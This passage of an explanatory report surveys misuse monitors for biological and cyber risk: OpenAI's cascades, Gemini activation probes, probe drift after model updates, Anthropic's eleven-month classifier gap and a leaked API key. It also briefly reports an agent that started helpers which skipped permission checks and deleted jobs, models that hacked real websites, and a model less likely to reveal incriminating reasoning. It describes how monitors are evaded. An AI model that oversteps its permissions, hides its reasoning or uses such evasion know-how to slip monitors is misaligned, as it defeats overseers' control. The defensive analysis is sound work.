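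OpenAI first faced this with a "High" biology model when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the same two-stage monitor covered all ChatGPT and API traffic to the model's "thinking" version and to the smaller "mini" form of that version. The statement of coverage does not mention the faster gpt-5-main or the "nano" version for developers.

Developers can attach a field called safety_identifier to their requests to tell end users apart. The field was optional at first. If OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biological information from a developer's product, it would recommend using the field, and it could withdraw access from a developer who declined. OpenAI could also require identity or payment information before allowing access to the models.

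Once the identifier field is in use, OpenAI can act against one end user without cutting off the whole product. It may hold a flagged user's answers until the monitor has checked them, or monitor answers as the model writes them and interrupt dangerous ones. It can also reject all future requests that carry that user's identifier. If it suspects the developer is trying to get around the safeguards, it can delay answers or suspend the developer's account. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI screens answers for biological and chemical risk without storing them.

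OpenAI therefore uses the same monitor for the API as for ChatGPT, but responds less directly. Developers assign the identifiers, so a banned user who can open a new account with the developer may look like a new person to OpenAI. In the September 2026 card, OpenAI still says that API customers with many end users "can include" the identifier.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the monitors from ChatGPT agent without retesting them and republished the same recall figures. This was partly justified because the monitors read text and do not depend on the model's internal workings. But GPT-5 writes different text, because OpenAI trained it to give as much help as its policy allowed, often through a safe, general answer where earlier models would have refused outright. That could produce more answers close to the line between general explanation and practical help, one of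 the distinctions OpenAI had chosen for the monitor's hard test cases.

The approach then seems to have changed little for several months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the model's safeguards as similar to those of earlier models in the series. However, GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model for which OpenAI added safeguards against "High" cyber capability. By the time of Astra, biology and cyber shared a monitor design.

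The larger change came with GPT-5.6 later in 2026, when OpenAI added activation probes, which it calls activation classifiers and trains separately for each model. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) presents them as a way to detect cyber misuse, but the system card for Astra describes them as part of the shared design. If a probe detects that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. OpenAI uses this pause for "higher risk use cases".

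A two-stage monitor still covers all conversations. For Astra, the first stage combines probes with an updated topic classifier. If any of them flags an exchange, it goes to the second stage, a specially trained "safety reasoner" that OpenAI likens to gpt-oss-safeguard, its published model for judging text against a written policy. The reasoner blocks high-risk answers and restricts some dual-use help, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, unless the customer has vetted access.

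Using several first-stage classifiers should reduce the number of exchanges that never reach the reasoning monitor. On the 2025 figures, though, even a perfect first stage would raise overall recall only from about 80% to 84%, because the reasoning monitor would still miss 16% of the hard cases. Further improvement would have to come from the reasoning monitor, and OpenAI says only that it performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

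OpenAI also changed how it reports performance. In 2025 it gave recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct) for each stage. In the Astra card it reports the two stages' performance together, on a new test set that mixes borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators had found, and synthetic examples. A combined test is a better guide to what gets through, because readers don't have to estimate it by multiplying results from unrelated test sets. But readers can't tell from the combined results which stage is failing, or, because the test set changed, whether the monitor has improved since ChatGPT agent.

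OpenAI does give comparable results for the models' own responses to biology requests, without the monitors:

| Type of request | Desired result | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe response | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual use | Safe response | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless | No unnecessary refusal | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5 on both kinds of risky request, but it refused far fewer harmless ones. Astra was safer than either model and kept all but about one percentage point of Sol's gain on harmless requests. The monitors therefore have less to catch, although the requests that still get past the model may be the hardest to recognise.

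OpenAI trains the model separately from the classifiers so that their errors are less alike, which is the Frontier Model Forum's condition for layered safeguards to be useful. OpenAI has since extended the Astra card to cover GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and "dots", which are always-on agents that run on Astra.

### What outside testers found

Before the launch of ChatGPT agent, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them all. The institute had seen the policy text and the monitors' reasoning, which an ordinary attacker would not have. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three attacks that got past some but not all of the defences. It thought the agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in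 a similar way.

FAR.AI also warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. This warning has become more relevant because Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

For GPT-5, the monitor appeared to do better in red teaming than its 83.8% recall would suggest. Red teamers on a platform run by Gray Swan, a security company, made 28,367 attempts to get answers about biological weapons and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports, which OpenAI grouped into six types. OpenAI examined ten of each type and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two were grading errors. In a separate campaign, 19 biologists spent about 380 hours attacking the model through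 the API. Only three of their 46 reports contained anything of practical use for a weapon, and OpenAI says the monitor would have blocked those too. These results are encouraging, but the 60 Gray Swan examples covered only six types of jailbreak, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 different techniques would be.

Another tester, FAR.AI, found a possible attack on the whole system in 80 hours, but it made the model's answers much worse. The UK institute found several jailbreaks that got past GPT-5's refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged the output of most of them, but one evaded every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when the company published the system card. OpenAI argued that anyone developing that jailbreak would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account, but losing the account would not stop someone else from using the finished jailbreak.

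SecureBio tested Astra's safeguards with BioTIER, a set of requests it had sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own test of severe requests gave a much higher figure, 99.8%, but that test counts a safe, general answer as a success, while BioTIER requires a block or an answer with no real substance. When testing Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers it didn't count as refusals varied considerably in risk, so Astra's answers to the remaining 17% aren't all dangerous.

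Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra and received feedback on which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but most of the detail OpenAI gives about the scoring concerns cyberattacks, so the result is weaker evidence about biology.

The stricter safeguards also blocked more harmless requests. Astra allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests in BioTIER, compared with 99% for Sol.

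## Google DeepMind's probes inside Gemini

Anthropic's newest classifier and OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra both start with activation probes. Google DeepMind also uses probes in its Gemini models and has published a detailed account of where they fail. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

In their main study, Kramár and colleagues looked only at cyber misuse and only at the user's input. They expect many of the findings to apply to other kinds of misuse, which is plausible because a dangerous biology question can resemble ordinary research, just as a harmful cyber request can closely resemble a defender's. But a monitor that reads only the input can't tell whether the model refused or gave useful help. Anthropic and OpenAI check their models' answers, and it is still unclear how well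 probes like these would do that.

The findings informed the probes that Google has put into user-facing versions of Gemini to detect cyber misuse. Kramár and colleagues do not report how much traffic those probes cover or what happens after a probe flags possible misuse.

### From internal states to a score

A language model processes text in successive stages called layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called the model's internal states, carry information about the text so far, including its subject and often its purpose. A probe computes a score from these states, and Google's probes use the states from a layer halfway through the model.

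The simplest kind is a linear probe. If *x*ⱼ is the list of numbers for token *j*, and *w* is a list of learned weights of the same length, the token's score is *w*·*x*ⱼ, the weighted sum of those numbers. To score an input of *n* tokens, the probe can take the average:

*f* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Developers train the probe on inputs labelled harmful or harmless. Training adjusts *w* and a constant *b* until σ(*f* + *b*) is close to 1 for the harmful inputs and close to 0 for the others. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the result is above a chosen threshold, the system can step in before the model answers.

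The model computes its internal states anyway, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of this at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of using a language model as the monitor. A language-model monitor as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of the service.

### How averaging hides a short passage

Averaging works badly when only a small part of a long input is dangerous. Suppose that each token in a dangerous passage scores +4, each harmless token scores −1, and the system acts on any input whose average score is above 0. If 50 of an input's 200 tokens are dangerous, the average is (50 × 4 − 150 × 1)/200 = +0.25, and the system acts. If the same 50 tokens are in a 900,000-token input, the average is almost exactly −1, and the system does not act.

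Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because a harmless input of the same length would also average about −1, and the two averages would differ by far less than the ordinary variation between texts.

The probe could use the highest token score instead of the average, but then a single token scored too high would be enough to cause a false alarm, and a longer text has more chances for such a mistake. A compromise is to average the scores over short stretches of, say, ten tokens and use the highest average.

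| Input (invented numbers) | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest 10-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 50 of them dangerous | +0.25 | +4 | +4 |
| 900,000 tokens, 50 of them dangerous | −0.9997 | +4 | +4 |
| 900,000 harmless tokens, one wrongly scored +6 | −0.99999 | +6 | −0.3 |

Only the last method gets all three inputs right. It would still fail if ten harmless tokens in a row had high scores, as they might in a technical discussion of malware.

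### What happened on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short prompts. Only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. They left out long inputs because the internal states for up to a million tokens per example do not fit into the memory of the chips used for training. The one probe they did train on long inputs cost 22 times as much to train.

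Kramár and colleagues then tested the probes on material that differed from the training data, including harmful requests accompanied by large amounts of code, escalating conversations, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reworded to get past a monitor. The tests also included long harmless inputs, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For each probe design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on a separate validation set.

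Several designs used "attention", a second set of learned weights that determines how much each token's score counts towards the average. A probe can have several sets of these weights in parallel. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study computes this weighted average within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed |
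|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Attention probe, highest token for each scorer | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

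The linear probe missed only 13.7% of short attacks, so it had learned to recognise them. It failed on long inputs because averaging scores across tokens diluted the signal from the dangerous ones. Attention weights helped a little, but hundreds of thousands of small weights on harmless tokens can still add up to more than a large weight on a few dangerous ones. Using only the highest-scoring token caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long inputs, which would make the probe useless for monitoring programmers who submit whole codebases.

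The selected design mostly solved the long-input problem without training on any long inputs, but it missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and more than two-fifths of the reworded ones. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

An overall score can hide such failures. Kramár and colleagues took a weighted average of the errors, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The plain attention probe missed nearly nine in ten long attacks, yet its score of 3.53% was slightly better than the 3.71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheap language model.

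Whether probes beat language models also depends on how errors are weighted. In the main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, scoring 2.04% against 2.64% for the selected probe. An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a fifth as much weight, and the probe did better, scoring 0.88% against Flash's 1.32%. A provider looking for weapons work would presumably give missed attacks more weight, which favours the language model.

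Kramár and colleagues also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the best ones. It tried about 2,500 designs. The final one scored 2.53% overall, compared with 3.53% for the attention probe the search started from. They then used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for their automated attacker, which raised the attacker's success rate in a single attempt from 20% to 26%. Better models can therefore help both defenders and attackers, though this experiment was too small to show which gain more.

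### Asking a language model about the doubtful cases

The selected probe had a false positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary short coding prompts, which is far too high for reviewers to read every flag. Google's solution is a cascade, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but it passes different cases to the next stage.

The cascade has two thresholds. The system treats an input as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies only the inputs in between. By contrast, in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cascades, a second model checks every input that the first stage flags as suspicious or related to biology, including those flagged with the most confidence.

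The probe and Flash together made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Accuracy can improve even though Flash receives fewer cases, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. The paper says in one place that about 8% of cases were sent to Flash, and in another that about 3% were. A fiftyfold saving fits the lower figure better, unless the inputs sent to Flash were shorter than average. The error margins are wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

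As in any cascade, an attack that the first stage confidently classifies as harmless never reaches the second model, so a better language model would not have made up for the probes that failed on long inputs.

### Dangerous words in harmless conversations

Biologists use many of the same words as someone seeking a weapon. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing probes rely too heavily on such words. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, started from the training method of Cunningham and colleagues, which gives most weight to the highest-scoring stretches of an exchange.

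He and colleagues replaced that weighting with a plain average of the *K* highest window scores:

*z* = (1/*K*) Σ *z̄*ₜ,

where *z̄*ₜ is the average score of the 16 tokens ending at position *t*, and the sum runs over the *K* windows with the highest averages. They set *K* to 8. The probe learns to give a harmful exchange high scores in several windows, and to keep even the eight most suspicious windows of a harmless exchange low. A second change penalises the probe if its scores in the suspicious parts of a harmless exchange vary sharply. Applying this penalty to harmful exchanges as well made detection worse, probably because real evidence of harm can be scattered through a conversation.

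A new window ends at every token, so one odd token falls into 16 overlapping windows and could produce all eight of the highest scores. Requiring separate pieces of evidence may therefore contribute less to the method's success than He and colleagues suggest, but the improvement in their tests is large.

They tested it on two collections of exchanges about biology. One combined 7,000 attacks from Anthropic's earlier research with 11,000 harmless conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The other contained biology conversations, some of which broke the rules. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless exchanges, recall rose by 35.55% over Anthropic's earlier method. That figure is probably in percentage points, because the gain on another measure in the same comparison is given that way.

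The AUROC, a more common measure, rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Most of the AUROC reflects false positive rates too high for any provider to tolerate, so a probe can have an excellent AUROC and still miss many attacks at a usable threshold.

He and colleagues also tested their own version of Google's selected design, using Meta's Llama 3.1 as the monitored model. They used a measure from 0 to 100 that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The design scored 93.4 on the first collection, where the harmless examples were mostly everyday chat, but 19.6 on the biology conversations, where the harmless examples were also about biology. The new method scored 96.0 and 68.3. These results are a reason not to assume that a probe design that works for cyber misuse will also work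 for biological weapons.

The new method has limits too. All the probes and a fine-tuned language model did worse on 448 harmless prompts that each contained an alarming biological term. Some of the failures were on prompts from players asking for advice on a video game about spreading a disease. Long professional discussions also remain difficult to classify. He and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who knew about the probe and tried to evade it.

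On the chemical-weapons tests, the new method scored higher with larger Qwen3 models, rising from 76.2 with 8 billion parameters to 79.0 with 14 billion and 80.5 with 32 billion. Larger models may represent a user's purpose more clearly, which would help a probe. But this is limited evidence that probes keep up with better models, because the comparison covers only three sizes of one model family and the test attacks did not become more sophisticated as the models grew.

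### How much do internal states add?

Some researchers hope that probes can detect signs of misuse that do not appear in the text. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea. They trained some monitors on the model's internal states from the original exchange and others on states from the same model reading a reformatted or paraphrased copy. The original states improved the AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative.

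The monitors' task was to detect whether a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed the model's answer, which is different from detecting weapons requests. If the result also holds for misuse, the main advantage of probes is that they need little compute. That is still a substantial advantage, because it lets a provider run a probe on every exchange.

The saving matters less if small changes in the input disrupt the probe. Even typos can do this. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a misspelling causes a large shift in the model's internal states at the changed token, and that the shift fades over the tokens that follow. A probe that averages over several tokens should be affected less than one that reads a single token, but a provider has to test that.

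A first-stage monitor that uses little compute therefore makes most sense with a low threshold and a second monitor to check what it flags. Developers should also test the first stage separately on each kind of input that matters, including long inputs, because an average over ordinary traffic would have hidden the failures in Google's tests.

### Does each new model need a new probe?

OpenAI reused its text monitors for GPT-5 but trains its probes separately for each model. A probe depends on one model's internal states, and further training can change what those states represent.

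When a model is updated, its probe may not need full retraining, but leaving the probe unchanged is risky. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on publicly available models, set the thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then ran the same probes on updated versions of the models. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, and AUROC changed by at most 0.0058. But in the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

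The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons. In one it fell by at least half, which unintentionally makes a monitor more permissive. A provider that checked only the AUROC would have missed these changes. Shire and Kim fixed the problem by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold, which brought the false positive rate back to about 1%.

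Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found more serious damage. He changed two small open-weight models in 12 ways and tested probes trained on the originals. Storing a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory had little effect. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, cut the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Across all the updates, probes for harmful requests lost a median of ten percentage points of recall at a 1% false positive rate.

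Newly trained probes recovered most of the performance that Duan's old probes had lost, which suggests that the models still represented harmfulness but in a slightly different way. Duan could also repair the old probes by using unlabeled examples to convert the new model's states to resemble the old model's. This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair. When Shire and Kim tried similar conversions, the AUROC held up but the false positive rate often stayed well away from its target, so a provider would still have to reset the threshold.

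Probes can also keep working after larger changes to a model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on four base models had similar accuracy on a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. On a separate set of prompts, though, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

Moving a probe to an unrelated model is harder, because the new model's internal states may differ in number as well as meaning. Developers can learn a conversion between the two models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used this method to move probes from a very small model to a somewhat larger one, but the probes did poorly on tasks involving code and language identification until they were retrained. Retraining is safer for a major new model, and it need not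 take much work if a few thousand short examples are enough, as they were for Google. Repeating the tests on jailbreaks, long inputs and expert conversations probably takes more work.

Another option is to keep a separate small model just for monitoring. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes running other models' transcripts through Qwen3-8B and applying a probe trained on Qwen3-8B's hidden states. The probe could detect malicious instructions planted in material the other models had processed, without being retrained for each model. A provider could therefore keep the same probe whenever it replaced its main model, but it would have to pay to run the small model on every exchange.

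## Eleven months of unfiltered contractor traffic, and who can check

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with Claude models and rate the answers. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,660 each. Most could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, many of whom had no screening that could stop even a CB-1 actor, someone who wants a known weapon. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors,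 for instance as a red teamer.

The gap opened in the month that Anthropic first released a model with these classifiers, so the platforms had never had the protection.

### How one setting disabled two safeguards

The cause was a software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking of dangerous answers and the recording of classifier alerts. If only the blocking had failed, reviewers would still have received the alerts and could have acted on the accounts. Instead, no alert reached anyone, and the only remaining evidence was in the stored conversations.

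The absence of alerts was a clue to the fault. In a December 2025 trial, Anthropic's newest classifier system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 alerts over the eleven months, or roughly 200 a day. Contractors may ask about biology less often than other users, but even a hundredth of that rate would mean two alerts a day. If alerts arrive independently, the chance of a week without one at that lower rate would be about one in a million. Some of the contractors were red teamers, whose job was to ask for forbidden material. Counting alerts separately for each source of traffic would probably have exposed the fault within days. Sending a harmless test message through every route each morning, written so that the classifiers always flag it, would probably have done the same.

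In its May 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic committed to keep checking that its protections remained sufficient. But its first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not treat the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. Anthropic had tested at length whether the classifiers recognised dangerous requests, but it seems to have put much less effort into confirming that they were switched on everywhere.

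### The search through old conversations

After finding the gap, Anthropic prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content and ran it on every message people had sent through the platforms during that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | No reading reported |
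| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractor work | 62 | All |

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The search is good evidence that contractors did not openly misuse the models on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about whether one careful person did. Sonnet 5 flagged about nine transcripts per million exchanges, while the live system refused about 500 exchanges per million in the December trial. These rates are not strictly comparable, because a transcript can contain many exchanges and the contractors may have had other interests. Even so, a search that returns only "high risk" cases probably uses a high threshold, which lowers recall. The 378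 red-teaming transcripts show that Sonnet 5 could recognise dangerous requests, but not how many it missed.

The model may also have had too little information. The Next Web's description suggests that it judged the contractors' messages without the answers, whereas Anthropic's newest live classifier scores messages and answers together.

The handling of the red-teaming transcripts is harder to defend. Anthropic had identified a red-teaming job as a likely way in for an attacker, yet its staff read only 30 of these transcripts. If the sample came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 flagged, and five of those came from an attacker, there was a 66% chance that the sample contained none of the five. With ten, the chance would still be 43%. Even reading all 378 might not have exposed an attacker, because a red teamer and an attacker posing as one could send exactly the same messages. Anthropic would need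 to compare the conversations with each person's assigned work to tell them apart.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of Anthropic's report by the security blog rud.is, points out that the argument from short conversations rests on Anthropic's assumption that a weapon would take weeks of questions. But the contractors averaged 2,660 exchanges each, so one could have spread repeated questions over many short conversations. Anthropic argues in its report for keeping customers' data for 30 days because the requests in a weapons project may look harmless one at a time. A search that judges each transcript separately would miss that pattern too.

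Anthropic's conclusion is probably still right. Very few people want to build a biological weapon, and a contractor who did would have had no obvious way to know before taking the job that the filters were off. The models also still had their refusal training, although feedback work can involve models whose training is unfinished. These reasons don't depend on the search of the transcripts, which adds only modest support.

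### The key to Mythos Preview

In another failure on the same data-collection platforms, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had not released to the public.

The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview with no blocking by biological classifiers. In April 2026 someone outside the company tipped off Anthropic, which contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. According to Anthropic, nobody obtained customer data or the model's weights (the parameters needed to run a copy). eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* describes what is probably the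 same incident, in which a group gained unauthorised access through a vendor, and reports that Anthropic had no evidence that it spread beyond the vendor's system.

Anthropic responded quickly to the tip, but it had not detected the access on its own. The tip arrived in the same month that the longer classifier gap ended. That may be a coincidence, or investigating the key may have led staff to look at the platforms more closely.

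### Why Anthropic changed its February rating

Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low" in February. It now says that the risk its models posed at that time was "low". Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), a French report, gives the new wording as low but not negligible. (The August report also raised the rating for harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but Anthropic attributes that change to incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

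Raising the rating is consistent with reporting no misuse, because the rating concerns what could have happened. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk was low on the assumption that its classifiers would screen anyone seeking a model's help with a weapon, but about 50,000 people could use the models without that screening.

The correction also casts doubt on the present rating. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it think "there is an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Other incidents support this concern. rud.is recounts one in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's use of AI. Old instructions caused the agent to start helpers that skipped permission checks, and one helper deleted many jobs. Staff learned of the agents from the deletion. Anthropic believes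 the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, raises a similar case. During some evaluations, models had internet access that Anthropic had not intended, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this through a review of old records that events at OpenAI had prompted. In all these cases, Anthropic learned of a gap because of visible damage, an outsider's tip or a retrospective search, and its routine monitoring had not raised the alarm.

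Anthropic has since begun to address part of the problem. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider offline monitoring of the company's internal agents and new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The exemption on the feedback platforms was also accidental, so these controls are a sensible remedy if Anthropic extends them to contractors.

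### Who outside Anthropic could have found it

The contractors were in the best position to notice that their traffic was unfiltered, since a red teamer who asked for weapons help and never had an answer cut off might have wondered why. But contractors could not see the settings, and they had no particular reason to expect blocking on a platform built for testing. They also worked for vendors, who may not have passed on a contractor's concerns.

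Researchers who attack the public version of Claude could not have found the gap, since the classifiers worked there. Outside testers with special access would have had to test the contractor route specifically. In February and March 2026, while the gap was open, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, but this test could not have revealed the gap because the contractor platforms were a different system.

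Reviews of the Risk Reports have had similar limits. METR examined the February report's section on automated research and objected, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that the argument overlooked how research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. The review was a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it did not cover the biology section, and a reviewer who reads a company's account of its classifiers cannot tell from the text that one route lacks them.

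GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's rules require independent outside review of a report only if it concerns a "highly capable" model, a very high bar, and Anthropic has significantly redacted it. According to Anthropic's history of its policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission, has also been able to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers since April 2026. The Trust did not request a review of the August report.

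The August report did include a review by Claude Mythos 5, which had access to Anthropic's internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes, the model produced several criticisms that Anthropic accepted as fair, including that Anthropic had entirely redacted an informative incident it could have described in general terms. However, the review covered the section on misalignment, not the one on biological weapons, and it was not an independent audit because Anthropic made the model.

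The public therefore depends on what Anthropic chooses to look for and disclose, though in this case it disclosed a good deal. thezvi, who had been sceptical of the Risk Reports, came to value them for revealing alarming things that Anthropic did not have to reveal, on the assumption that it had not left out the worst. But bad publicity can discourage voluntary disclosure. Anthropic drew critical headlines for admitting the gap, while its rivals have published nothing comparable about their own safeguards, which could mean that they have no such gaps, have not looked, or have looked and kept quiet. Anthropic's September report on misuse also presents only some of the cases the company found (Anthropic, 2026).

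### What the law requires

Legislators have started to replace voluntary disclosure with legal requirements, but most of these concern written safety plans and serious harm. They largely don't cover safeguard failures with no known victim.

| Rule | Start | Safeguards and monitoring | Incident reports | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No required audit |
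| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar published framework | Within 72 hours | No general audit duty |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Developers assess and reduce systemic risks; the code adds monitoring after release | Without undue delay; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | The code calls for independent evaluation, with exceptions |
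| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls | No legal duty | An external auditor, by voluntary commitment |

California's law was in force for the last months of the gap. It defines a critical safety incident mainly by harm, such as death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights or after a developer loses control of a model. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Neither the missing classifiers nor the stolen API key seems to meet this definition, because Anthropic knows of no injury and nobody took the weights.

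The duty to follow a published framework is more promising. If a company's framework promised classifiers on all traffic and the company left out its contractors, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but would first have to learn of the omission. California also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption would probably cover a "very low" risk rating from a company that didn't know about the gap.

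SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. The contractors who might have noticed the missing filters would generally not qualify. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

New York came closer to covering this kind of failure. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 counted the critical failure of a technical or administrative control as a safety incident if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law. The Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so neither version applied to the contractor gap.

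The European Union gives its regulator the strongest powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include chemical and biological weapons under the EU's code of practice. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the law, and those that sign are expected to keep monitoring a model after release and to give independent evaluators access. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Here too, developers must report serious incidents mainly when they cause harm, though the code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which might include the theft of a key to an unreleased model. Anthropic had closed both gaps before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

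*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the White House accord as a voluntary agreement whose commitments include internal controls and outside auditing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but no court can enforce it. How much an auditor would find depends on the scope of the audit. Checking only the systems listed in Anthropic's February report would have missed the contractor platforms. An auditor would probably have found the gap quickly by asking for a list of every route to a model and sending a test message through each.

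## Traffic the monitors do not reach

Anthropic left its contractor platforms unfiltered by mistake, but AI companies also exempt some traffic on purpose. Many businesses have contracts that forbid the provider from keeping what they send. Others buy models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the developer may never see their requests. When someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware, no company sees the requests.

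### Who keeps what

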